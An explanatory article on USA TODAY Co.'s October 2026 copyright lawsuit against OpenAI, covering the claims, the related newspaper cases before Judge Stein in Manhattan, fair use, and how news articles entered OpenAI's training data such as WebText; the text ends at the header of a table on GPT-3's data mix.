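# USA TODAY Co.'s 2026 copyright lawsuit against OpenAI

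## The lawsuit and the company that filed it

On October 8, 2026, USA TODAY Co., which publishes *USA TODAY* and more than 200 local titles across the United States, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Thirteen affiliated publishers joined the suit. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of articles from 19 newspapers to build and run its chatbot, ChatGPT, and they seek more than $250 million. The case, *USA Today Co., Inc. v. OpenAI Foundation*, No. 1:26-cv-08892, is before the federal court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan, where OpenAI is already defending similar suits by other newspapers. The case has just begun, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

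### What the publishers allege and what they want

The law firm Rothwell Figg, which also represents the New York *Daily News* and its sister papers in an earlier suit, filed the 79-page complaint. The fullest public summary is PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026). PayAuthors is a website that tracks AI copyright filings for authors, and it labels everything in this filing an allegation. The summary names the publishers of the *Detroit Free Press*, the *Des Moines Register*, the *Arizona Republic*, the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and Louisville's *Courier Journal* among the plaintiffs. The *Indianapolis Star* and Nashville's *Tennessean* appear in an exhibit. These seven papers and *USA TODAY* are eight of the 19.

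Local newsrooms treated the suit as local news. In Kentucky, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* (Goodman and Sonka, 2026) led with the Louisville paper's part in it. Still, the suit involves only 19 newspapers, fewer than one in ten of the company's titles. A publisher generally cannot sue over an American work until it has registered the copyright, and the company may have registered its larger papers more consistently than its smaller ones, though this is speculation.

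The publishers bring three claims. The main one is that OpenAI itself infringed their copyrights by copying articles without permission. The second is vicarious infringement, which makes a company liable for other people's infringement when it could have stopped them and profits from the infringement. The third falls under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts the removal of copyright management information, such as the title, author and copyright notice attached to a work.

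These claims concern both how OpenAI trained its models and what ChatGPT shows its users. The publishers say that WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI assembled for an early model, held 83,266 entries from usatoday.com, and that later collections used to train GPT-3 and its successors also contained their articles. According to PayAuthors, the publishers attached answers from GPT-5.6, a 2026 OpenAI model, in which they say the model retrieved and reproduced their articles. They also accuse OpenAI of training its models to summarize articles instead of linking to them.

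According to PayAuthors' summary, the publishers quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Britain's House of Lords that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". That attribution needs a small correction. Lawyers for the Daily News (2026) group also rely on the House of Lords evidence in an amended complaint from June, but in a footnote they attribute it to OpenAI, not Altman, and cite it as written evidence to a committee inquiry, dated December 5, 2023. In it, OpenAI wrote that a model trained only on century-old public domain works "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs. The Daily News group calls this an admission. OpenAI did admit that it needs copyrighted text, but it did not concede the disputed point, which is whether it needs permission.

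The publishers want a jury trial, an order against further copying and, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI*, the destruction of any GPT model trained on their journalism. If their account of the training data is right, that last demand, read literally, would cover GPT-3 and many later models. The sum they seek is modest by the standards of this litigation. Gennaro's *Newspapers Seek $10B in Latest OpenAI Copyright Suit, Its 18th* describes nine regional newspaper publishers who demanded more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither demand measures a proven loss. The law allows fixed sums for each infringed work, so a plaintiff can seek a very large total without first showing what the copying cost it.

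The publishers did not name Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner and a defendant in several earlier newspaper suits, as a defendant, but they cite a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct.

### The company formerly known as Gannett

Frank Gannett and his partners started the business that became Gannett in 1906, when they bought a half-interest in a newspaper in Elmira, New York. It grew by buying local papers, and in 1982 it launched *USA TODAY* as a national daily. In 2019 the owner of GateHouse Media, another large chain, bought Gannett and took its name. The combined company renamed itself USA TODAY Co. in November 2025.

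USA TODAY Co.'s revenue fell 7.4% from a year earlier to $519.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. Its net loss narrowed from $39.2 million to $4.6 million, partly because of gains on asset sales and a tax benefit. Digital revenue, now 48% of the total, fell 5.1% to $249.3 million, but revenue from digital-only subscriptions grew for the third consecutive quarter. The company has begun a program to cut annual costs by $100 million.

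The chief executive, Michael Reed, blamed inflation and changes in how consumers search. The search changes matter to the lawsuit because readers who get an answer from a chatbot may never click through to a newspaper. But those changes also include Google's AI summaries, among other things, and Reed did not single out ChatGPT in his remark.

24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) put the company's market value at under $900 million in early November and its debt at $952.9 million. $250 million is more than a quarter of that market value. The company is also suing Google over its advertising technology, in an antitrust case that goes to trial on April 5, 2027. It puts its damages in that case at $901 million through 2024, before any tripling.

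USA TODAY Co. has licensed its journalism to the AI search company Perplexity, the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reported.

Editor and Publisher described USA TODAY Co. as one of the largest publishers "by footprint" to take OpenAI to court. That is fair for the company, but its lawsuit is mid-sized. The suit involves nineteen newspapers, more than the eight dailies owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital that sued in April 2024, but far fewer than the nearly 400 that *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (Constantin, 2026) counted in a June 2026 suit. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that those 400 titles belong to more than 30 publishers, which averages about 13 each. USA TODAY Co. is a much larger owner. OODA Loop's *8 Daily Newspapers Sue OpenAI and Microsoft Over A.I* called Alden the country's second-largest newspaper operator,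 and the largest at the time was Gannett, as USA TODAY Co. was then named.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when PayAuthors published its summary on October 17. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running page OpenAI keeps on its best-known newspaper case, sets out the company's general view and has entries as late as October 30, 2026. OpenAI argues there that training on publicly available text is fair use because it is a "transformative, non-expressive" analysis of the text that neither replaces the originals nor harms their markets. The company also says that it has worked with news organizations since 2023, including through licensing partnerships, and that publishers can control whether its crawlers use their pages for search results or for training.

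OpenAI's claim that the *Times*'s business is "healthier than ever" would be hard to make about USA TODAY Co., whose revenue fell 7.4% in a quarter. OpenAI makes another argument on the same page that fits struggling publishers better, which is that the industry's financial troubles began before ChatGPT existed. Gannett's history supports this, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT has made those troubles worse.

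### What copyright covers

The publishers say OpenAI should have paid for content it used for free, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*. Whether it should have paid depends first on what a newspaper owns.

Copyright protects expression, meaning a writer's particular words and their arrangement, but not facts. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company could not stop a rival from copying the names and numbers in its directory, however much work had gone into compiling them. The same rule applies to news. If a reporter at the *Detroit Free Press* spent six months establishing that a city official had steered contracts to a relative, every other outlet could report that finding the next morning in its own words without infringing the paper's copyright, but could not copy the paper's paragraphs.

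Copyright law does not protect the work of finding facts, which is uncomfortable for newspapers because that work is the expensive part of journalism. This also makes it harder for publishers to challenge summaries than verbatim copies. A summary that conveys only the facts does not infringe, but one that follows an article's structure and phrasing closely enough may, and there is no clear line between the two.

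Some journalism, such as an investigative feature or a column, also contains more protectable expression than the rest. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* recounts that, in the September 2026 briefing in the earlier news cases, OpenAI chose examples that favor its side, pointing to works that it says have only thin protection: a page of sports scores from the summer of 1941, TV listings for the 1976 Winter Olympics, and a tally of how much snow fell in Colorado on one day in October 2023.

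"Copying" has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The Copyright Act gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and a reproduction is any version fixed in a physical object, such as a hard drive, for more than a fleeting moment, whether or not anyone reads it. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the appeals court whose decisions bind Manhattan's federal judges held that video data stored in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds was not fixed. A file kept on a server for months lasts far longer than that. So if OpenAI saved the publishers' articles to a training collection, it almost certainly copied them in the legal sense, and the remaining question is whether it was allowed to.

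That is where fair use comes in. Fair use is a defense that allows some copying without permission. The publishers must first show that OpenAI copied protected expression, and OpenAI must then justify the copying. Congress told judges to weigh at least four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the work copied;
- how much of the work the copier took, relative to the whole;
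- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than tallying them. When they consider the purpose of the use, they ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or gives the work a new character. The effect on the market, or market harm, often carries great weight too. News articles are at a disadvantage on the nature of the work because courts give factual writing less protection than fiction.

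### How a model learns from an article, and how it looks one up

ChatGPT runs on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers copy text from the web, books and other sources, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software computes a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

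Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a program that can write fluently about city budgets, mostly without storing articles about them. But when a passage appears many times in the training text, the model can reduce its penalty by storing that passage nearly intact, and it may later repeat it word for word or close to it. Researchers call this regurgitation.

ChatGPT can also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and use them to write the answer. Software runs a search, pulls text from the pages it finds and gives that text to the model along with the question, without changing the model's weights. The publishers call this RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, while OpenAI calls it Browse or ChatGPT search. An article that the *Tennessean* publishes in the morning can therefore shape an answer that afternoon, months after pretraining ended.

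Training and retrieval call for different proof. The GPT-5.6 answers in the complaint, if PayAuthors describes them correctly, come from retrieval. They could show that ChatGPT reproduces articles it has just fetched, but they prove little about what the model absorbed in training. The 83,266 WebText entries are evidence about training, but they cannot show that ChatGPT ever gave a reader a *USA TODAY* article. Fair use could also come out differently for each process. A judge might accept that learning statistical patterns from an old article is transformative, yet reject a fair use defense when a chatbot gives a reader most of an article published that morning.

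## The other newspaper cases in Manhattan

A judge may rule on training and retrieval well before evidence-gathering begins in the USA TODAY case. In five earlier suits by news publishers, the two sides have already exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. In September 2026 they asked Judge Sidney Stein of the Manhattan federal court for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on questions where the important facts are not in real dispute. USA TODAY Co. is not a party to any of the five cases, but its case will probably have to wait for them.

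### How one judge came to have so many cases

When plaintiffs in different parts of the country sue the same defendant over the same conduct, a panel of seven federal judges can send all the suits to one judge for pretrial work. That judge supervises the exchange of evidence, rules on motions to dismiss and can grant summary judgment. Transferred cases that still need a trial normally go back to the courts where they began.

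In early 2025, authors, news publishers and a YouTube creator had twelve suits pending against OpenAI, four in Northern California and eight in Manhattan. OpenAI asked for a single judge in California to handle them all, but most of the plaintiffs opposed any transfer. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) instead put the suits before Stein in Manhattan, who already had six of the eight there. The panel reasoned that every suit would need the same complicated evidence about how OpenAI trained its models, and that separate judges might make inconsistent rulings. Some plaintiffs objected that their cases were too far along to combine. The panel disagreed because the lawyers had questioned only four witnesses under oath. By March 2026, they had held more than 180 such sessions.

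The consolidated case is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, No. 25-md-3143. The digital publisher Ziff Davis sued in Delaware, and its suit was later also transferred into the consolidated case.

The panel moves cases between districts, so it has no role when a suit starts in Manhattan, which is already the right district. Under the Manhattan court's own rules, a party can point out that a new case is related to an older one, and the judge who has the older case decides whether to take the new one. Judges can also combine related cases. Akin's *OpenAI and Microsoft Move to Consolidate Newspaper Cases and Compel Production* (2024) describes an early example. Six weeks after the *Daily News* group sued, OpenAI and Microsoft moved to combine its case with the *New York Times*'s, and the parties disagreed about little except the schedule.

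A publisher that wants to be in Manhattan benefits from filing there because the case can also go to trial there. Some publishers have filed elsewhere. Emmerich Newspapers sued in southern Mississippi, and the panel has conditionally transferred its suit to Stein, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI copyright cases by the law professor Edward Lee. A second Mississippi suit, by Boone Newsmedia, was still in its home district when Lee wrote. Lee's blog is a useful record of the litigation but not a neutral one, because he has also filed a brief in the litigation. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI quotes Lee's brief in support of its position.

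### The publishers who have sued

The *Times* sued first, in December 2023. The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued two months later, in one of the cases covered by *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI* (Bauder, 2024). Its case was narrower because it alleged the removal of copyright management information, not copyright infringement, according to the panel's order. The *Daily News* group sued in April 2024, followed by the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*. These four cases and one from Ziff Davis, whose sites include CNET, Mashable and IGN, are the five news cases now at summary judgment.

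Two other news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in the same month as The Intercept, but a judge later dismissed their case. The other publishers in the table below sued later. The nine papers that sued in November 2025 include the *Boston Herald*, the *Hartford Courant* and the *San Diego Union-Tribune*, according to The Decoder's *Copyright pressure mounts as OpenAI battles over newspapers and pirate libraries*. Richner Communications, a Long Island publisher, leads the suit on behalf of nearly 400 local papers. The *Seattle Times* and *Newsday* sued on September 4, 2026, the same day the parties in the older cases filed their summary judgment motions.

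| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Sum sought | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | *New York Times* | OpenAI, Microsoft | "Billions", no exact figure | Summary judgment motions pending |
| February 2024 | The Intercept | OpenAI, Microsoft | Unspecified | Summary judgment motions pending |
| April 2024 | *Daily News* group (eight papers) | OpenAI, Microsoft | Unspecified | Summary judgment motions pending |
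| June 2024 | Center for Investigative Reporting | OpenAI, Microsoft | Unspecified | Summary judgment motions pending |
| April 2025 | Ziff Davis | OpenAI | Unspecified | Summary judgment motions pending; claims over nine newer models on hold |
| November 2025 | Nine papers led by California Newspaper Partnership | OpenAI, Microsoft | More than $10 billion | Agreed to a stay, December 2025 |
| By December 2025 | *U.S. News & World Report* | OpenAI, Microsoft | No figure reported | Agreed to a stay, December 2025 |
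| June 24, 2026 | Richner Communications and other owners of nearly 400 local papers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Unspecified | Order to justify going ahead, June 29, 2026 |
| September 4, 2026 | *Seattle Times* and *Newsday* | OpenAI, Microsoft | No figure reported | No order reported |
| October 8, 2026 | USA TODAY Co. and 13 affiliates | OpenAI | More than $250 million | No order reported |

The table leaves out the Raw Story and AlterNet suit, the Mississippi suits and publishers outside the American news business. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Gracenote, which sells music and television data, have cases before Stein. WikiHow sued OpenAI in August 2026, and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil sued OpenAI and Microsoft the same month, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

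USA TODAY Co. and Ziff Davis are the only publishers in the table that did not sue Microsoft. Most of the newspaper suits name both OpenAI and Microsoft, including The Seattle Times and Newsday's *Complaint* (2026), filed five weeks before USA TODAY Co.'s. None of the coverage explains why USA TODAY Co. left Microsoft out. Doing so makes the case simpler, but a ruling against Microsoft in another case would therefore be of limited use to the company.

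### Where the USA TODAY suit stands

PayAuthors notes that the publishers filed USA TODAY Co.'s suit in the district that hosts the consolidated case, but does not name the judge. The suit could join the others there, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report that it had, that Stein had taken it or that anyone had put it on hold.

Earlier cases suggest, though, that the court will stay USA TODAY Co.'s suit (put it on hold). The nine papers led by California Newspaper Partnership sued in November 2025. By December 11 their suit was before Stein, whose *Order* (2025) gave them eleven days to explain why it should not wait for summary judgment rulings in four of the older cases. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits* (2025) reported on December 19 that both publishers had accepted a stay. Rothwell Figg, the firm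 that represented the nine papers, now represents USA TODAY Co.

Britannica and Gracenote also agreed to stays in April 2026. Britannica's case is paused until Stein rules on the summary judgment motions, and the parties must jointly propose next steps within 30 days of the rulings, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026). Either side can ask to restart the case sooner if it has a good reason. Stein also asked the nearly 400 local papers why they should not wait, five days after they sued, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). There is no public report of the outcome.

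Stein is unlikely to treat USA TODAY Co. differently. The company could argue that its case is about a newer model, or that ChatGPT is retrieving its articles every day while the company waits. The first argument might hurt the company, because new models mean new evidence to collect, and Stein has already declined to slow the older cases down for that.

One reason for USA TODAY Co. to file now, even with other cases ahead of its own, is that copyright claims expire after three years unless the owner sues. A pending suit may also strengthen the company's position if OpenAI decides to settle with publishers as a group, though nobody has reported such talks.

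### The calendar of the five news cases

Both sides moved for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) covers all five cases. OpenAI wants Stein to hold that pretraining and Browse, its name for retrieval, are fair use, according to PPC Land. It also argues that publishers gave implied permission for Browse to copy their pages until they blocked it, and that the claim over removed copyright management information fails. Microsoft moved separately for judgment on the *Times*'s and *Daily News* group's claims against it. The publishers asked Stein to hold that pretraining and Browse are not fair use, and asked for a finding of liability.

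Stein could deny all of these motions because the facts are too disputed, and send the cases to trial. He could also decide only some of the issues, for example by ruling for OpenAI on pretraining and leaving retrieval to a jury. The publishers want judgment only on articles that closely match text in the defendants' data, so even if they won everything they asked for, the remaining articles would still need a trial.

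The publishers filed their opposition to the defendants' motions on October 23. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a 76-page brief that disputes both fair use and implied permission. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that the schedule Stein approved in March set a November 6 deadline for the last replies, three weeks later than originally planned. The parties later got two more weeks for some of the briefing, which may have moved that deadline.

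The publishers' claims against OpenAI over retrieval, which their brief calls grounding, and over ChatGPT-style answers are on a later timetable. These claims are the part of the dispute closest to USA TODAY Co.'s evidence about GPT-5.6. In September the publishers sought summary judgment on such claims only against Microsoft. They said the claims against OpenAI were not ready because Stein had yet to decide a motion to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence. The *Times*, the *Daily News* and 15 other media organizations had filed that motion in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and accused OpenAI of acting in bad faith. Stein has since given the publishers until November 25 to seek summary judgment against OpenAI on those claims. OpenAI's response would be due on December 11 and any reply on December 18.

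The main motions also involve retrieval, because OpenAI asked for a ruling that Browse is fair use. But if the publishers pursue the later motion, Stein may prefer to read both sets of papers before ruling on either.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted about 50 briefs from outside people and organizations that wanted to advise the court. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on training, and the news publishers asked Stein to give the government's view "little weight".

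OpenAI and Microsoft have requested a hearing, but as of early December there were no reports of a hearing date or a ruling. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, written when the motions were filed in September, expected a decision "in the coming months" and a possible trial in 2027. By March, Lee no longer considered this case likely to produce a fair use ruling in 2026, and that guess looks likely to prove correct.

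### What the older cases no longer cover

Over two years Stein has cut the five cases down in two ways, by dismissing claims and by keeping newer models out.

In April 2025 Stein let the main infringement claims go ahead, along with claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had helped users infringe and had weakened newspapers' trademarks. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that he dismissed claims of unfair competition and claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, though some of the latter, over removed copyright management information, survived. He relied on that part of the ruling eight months later when he let Ziff Davis bring a similar claim.

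Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) in the Ziff Davis case, dated December 15, dismissed several claims. Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI unjustly enriched itself, but Stein held that this was in substance a copyright claim and that federal copyright law displaces it. Ziff Davis had also argued that OpenAI bypassed a technical barrier when its crawler ignored robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website to leave alone. Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass". He reasoned that such a sign does not control access to a lawn, and that walking past it is not breaking in. A trademark claim survived for Mashable but not for six other brands.

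In June 2026 OpenAI argued that a new Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, ruled out the claim that it had contributed to users' infringement, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. OpenAI reports on its litigation page that Stein dismissed further claims in the *Times* and Ziff Davis cases on August 6. By October the *Times* had three claims left against OpenAI, and Lee observed that they were the same three that USA TODAY Co. brought. This is probably not a coincidence, because Rothwell Figg had watched Stein test nearly every available theory in the *Daily News* case and could build the new complaint from the claims that remained.

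The limit on models matters more to USA TODAY Co. Ziff Davis had included nine models that the other cases did not cover: o1, o1 mini, o1-pro, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI asked Stein to put them aside, and he agreed. He weighed the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly against the burden on the defendant and the interests of the court, people outside the case and the public. Investigating nine more models would have required more witnesses and documents and delayed a decision on what he called "the core copyright issues". In the authors' cases, which are also part of the consolidated case, he struck references to GPT-5 and its successors and limited the dispute to models from GPT-3 through GPT-4o mini, according to Particle News.

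The five news cases are therefore mostly about older OpenAI technology. GPT-5.6 did not exist when Stein set the cutoff, but his reasoning would also exclude it. A judgment about GPT-4 would not automatically settle whether OpenAI trained a 2026 model lawfully, particularly if the company had since changed its sources, filters or licensing deals.

This limit does not apply to a new suit. Stein held that adding the newer models to cases already deep into discovery would take too much time. He did not rule that the models were lawful or that publishers could not sue over them. Discovery in the USA TODAY case has not begun, so it could cover GPT-5.6 from the start, including how often the model reproduces articles and what text OpenAI trained it on.

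Stein can still make the new case wait, and GPT-5.6 may then be old by the time anyone investigates it. The publishers' GPT-5.6 examples come from retrieval, so the publishers would still need OpenAI's records to connect the model's training to their articles. Ziff Davis may also start investigating at the same time, because Stein paused the company's claims over the nine models without dismissing them.

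### What a ruling would mean for USA TODAY Co.

If OpenAI wins, the ruling could end most of the five news cases, but it would not end USA TODAY Co.'s. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court confirmed that a judgment generally binds only the parties to the case, and it refused to bind a litigant just because an earlier one had wanted the same thing. The exceptions include a later plaintiff who secretly controlled the earlier case, but not one who merely hired the same law firm.

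The ruling also would not bind the next judge as precedent, because a federal trial judge's decisions do not bind other trial judges, or even the same judge in a later case. In an example from the consolidated case, another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, dismissed the Raw Story and AlterNet suit because the two sites had not shown a concrete injury from the removal of copyright management information. The case then moved to Stein, and the plaintiffs pointed out that he had reached a different conclusion on the same legal issue in the *Times* case (Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

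If Stein takes the USA TODAY suit, the company's lawyers would have to convince him either that he got the law wrong or that their newspapers are different. The second would be easier, because OpenAI's evidence about the *Times*'s growing business, for example, has little bearing on market harm to the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*. But arguing that the newspapers are different would not help much if Stein held that training is so transformative that this kind of harm hardly matters.

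The losing side will almost certainly appeal a final judgment to the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions on the law bind every federal trial judge in Manhattan. USA TODAY Co. could then lose on a legal question that it never had a chance to argue as a party.

If OpenAI loses the *Times* case, the rule that protects USA TODAY Co. would not protect OpenAI, because OpenAI was a party. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a shareholder sued a company over a misleading statement to investors. While that suit was pending, the Securities and Exchange Commission won its own case over the same statement after a four-day trial. The Supreme Court allowed the shareholder to use that result, so the company could not argue again that its statement was accurate. Lawyers call this offensive nonmutual collateral estoppel. If it applied here, USA TODAY Co. could treat a finding from the *Times*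 case as settled.

This favors later publishers, who can use a loss by OpenAI without being bound by a win. The Supreme Court saw the problem and left trial judges free to refuse when the result would be unfair. Its main concern was a plaintiff who could easily have joined the first case but chose to "wait and see". The shareholder in *Parklane* probably could not have joined the government's suit, but USA TODAY Co. could have sued in 2024, as the *Daily News* group did with the same lawyers. It waited until discovery in the older cases was over and the summary judgment motions were on file. OpenAI would surely raise this delay, which is the strongest reason to think that a judge might refuse.

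The Court's other concerns help OpenAI less. A judge may refuse if the defendant had little reason to fight hard the first time, but OpenAI clearly has reason to fight hard in a case over 10.8 million articles. A judge may also refuse if the defendant has won on the same issue elsewhere. OpenAI relies on two California rulings that treated AI training as fair use, but Meta and Anthropic won those rulings. If OpenAI beat one news publisher and lost to another, though, it could fairly argue that the loss shouldn't count for more than the win.

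Even if a judge allowed it, USA TODAY Co. could use only findings that the court in the first case actually made and needed for its decision. Those might include a finding that OpenAI built WebText by copying web pages, or that training on news articles is not transformative. A finding that ChatGPT took readers from the *Times* would not show that it took any from the *Des Moines Register*. USA TODAY Co. would still have to prove that it owned valid copyrights in its articles and that OpenAI copied them. OpenAI could still argue that findings about GPT-4 do not apply to GPT-5.6, and a ruling against Microsoft alone would not bind OpenAI.

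The earlier decision must also be final, or at least firm enough that a judge sees no reason to reopen it. A summary judgment ruling that leaves damages for a jury may not qualify, and could be reversed on appeal. OpenAI could also settle before there is a judgment. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end a separate case brought by authors. If OpenAI made a similar deal with the five groups of news publishers, USA TODAY Co. could cite the amount, but would probably have to prove its own case from the beginning.

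## How newspaper articles entered OpenAI's training data

If its case goes forward, USA TODAY Co. will have to show that OpenAI copied particular articles to train its models. OpenAI published a fair amount about the training data for GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) but largely stopped after that, so the evidence is good for the early models and limited for later ones. The older lawsuits have since revealed some of the missing details.

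### From a web page to a trained model

A hypothetical 750-word article about a water dispute, published on the *Arizona Republic*'s website in May 2017, would most likely have reached OpenAI through Common Crawl. This nonprofit has copied web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. Its crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, requests the article as a reader's browser would and saves what the newspaper's server sends back. Common Crawl, not OpenAI, makes this first copy.

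A paywall may not stop Common Crawl from collecting an article. Some news sites send the whole article and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it from nonsubscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI makes the second copy when it downloads the archive. It can also fetch pages itself, and since 2023 it has had a training crawler called GPTBot. According to Stein's *Opinion and Order*, Ziff Davis alleged that GPTBot ignored robots.txt. A publisher that blocks crawlers today can't take back what they copied earlier.

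A saved web page consists mostly of material other than the article. OpenAI describes thousands of lines of code and graphics specifications, from which its scripts extract the block of ordinary language. The extracted text is a third copy of the article, and it may lack the byline or copyright notice.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that for GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering it and removing near-duplicates. To filter the text, OpenAI trained a small program to tell pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary web pages, and favored the pages that resembled those sources. News articles in WebText therefore helped determine which other pages OpenAI kept. Even if the filter removed the *Republic*'s article before training, OpenAI had already copied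 it.

The Common Crawl text for GPT-3 was 45 terabytes before filtering. New York Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives that figure as the size of the training set for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is mistaken for at least GPT-3.

Software then splits the remaining text into tokens and gives each a number. The article becomes a list of about 1,000 numbers that people can't read but a computer can convert back into the original words. Under the Copyright Act, a copy can be something people can perceive only "with the aid of a machine or device", so the list is very probably a fourth copy.

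In pretraining, software repeatedly draws an excerpt from the collection and adjusts the model to predict it better. In an example from OpenAI's summary judgment brief against a group of book authors (OpenAI, 2026), the model might give "chicken" a probability of 35% and "beef" 20% after the words "drink red wine with". If the next word is "beef", the penalty is about 1.6.

Loading the excerpt into a chip's memory makes yet another copy, though it may be too brief to count under the *Cartoon Network* decision.

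The two sides disagree about whether the finished model is also a copy. OpenAI says the model does not store any particular excerpt during pretraining, while the *Daily News* group says its weights contain retrievable copies of many articles. The answer may differ from one article to another, because models can memorize passages that appear many times in the data. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the question of copying remains, because it would still have made the download, the extracted text and the list of tokens.

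### WebText and the 83,266 entries

OpenAI built the WebText dataset to train GPT-2, and Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 paper on the model. They wanted cleaner text than Common Crawl offered, but sorting the web by hand would have been expensive, so they relied on users of Reddit, a large discussion site where people post links and vote on them.

*WebText Background*, written for OpenWebText2, a project that recreated WebText, describes how OpenAI built the original collection. OpenAI gathered the links in Reddit posts up to December 2017 that had a score of at least 3. Reddit held only the links, so OpenAI had to fetch the pages from the linked sites. It removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, then cleaned the rest with rules that it did not fully disclose. The 45 million links yielded slightly more than 8 million documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text.

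WebText2, its successor, used the same method over a longer period, adding links from January to October 2018, according to a separate 2020 OpenAI paper on how models improve with size.

OpenAI never released the full WebText collection, but it published a list of the 1,000 most common web domains in it, according to Microsoft Azure's *gpt2 large*. Publishers have since used that list against OpenAI. Nieman Lab (2024) found more than 56,000 entries for Raw Story and AlterNet together. The *Daily News* group counted 145,220 entries for its eight papers, ranging from 6,130 for the *Pioneer Press* to 44,134 for the *Daily News*.

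PayAuthors reported USA TODAY Co.'s figure of 83,266 entries from usatoday.com, nearly twice the *Daily News*'s count. The figure probably comes from the same list.

The total number of entries for usatoday.com is good evidence that OpenAI collected pages from the site on a large scale, especially if the number is OpenAI's own, but much weaker evidence of which works OpenAI copied. Each entry is a web page, which might be an article, a photo gallery, a page of scores or an Associated Press story that USA TODAY Co. does not own. To sue over an article, the company has to match it to a copyright registration, and the total doesn't identify individual articles.

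It is also unclear whether the list reflects the data before or after OpenAI cleaned it. The 83,266 entries would be about 0.2% of the original 45 million links, or about 1% of the 8 million final documents. If the list reflects the data before cleaning, some of the *USA TODAY* pages may not be in the final collection.

USA TODAY Co.'s newspapers share stories, so the same article can appear on usatoday.com and on the *Tennessean*'s site. Software that removes duplicates may keep only one version. A low count for a local paper's domain could therefore understate how much of its journalism OpenAI had.

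The figure covers only one of the 19 newspapers in the suit, and only pages that Reddit users had linked to by the end of 2017, so it cannot by itself support the allegation that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of articles. The rest would have to come from other domains, WebText2 or Common Crawl. Common Crawl is the easiest to check because its archives are public. The publishers could look up which of their pages it saved, but they would still need OpenAI's records to know which pages passed the filter.

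Part of WebText is already public and searchable. OpenAI released 250,000 documents from the test set, which it used to measure how well GPT-2 handled unfamiliar text. It also gave an email address for people who wanted their work removed from WebText. If usatoday.com supplied 1% of WebText's documents, about 2,500 of its pages should be in that sample. Finding them would prove that OpenAI copied specific articles, but not that it trained GPT-2 on them, because the test set was held back from training.

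### Why a small collection counted for more in GPT-3

GPT-3 is the last major model for which OpenAI published a full breakdown of the pretraining data. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens from five sources. They drew more often on the sources they considered better, rather than using each source in proportion to its size. The table gives their figures, except the third column, which is calculated from the second.

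| Source | Tokens collected (billions) | Share of tokens collected | Share of training mix | Average times used |
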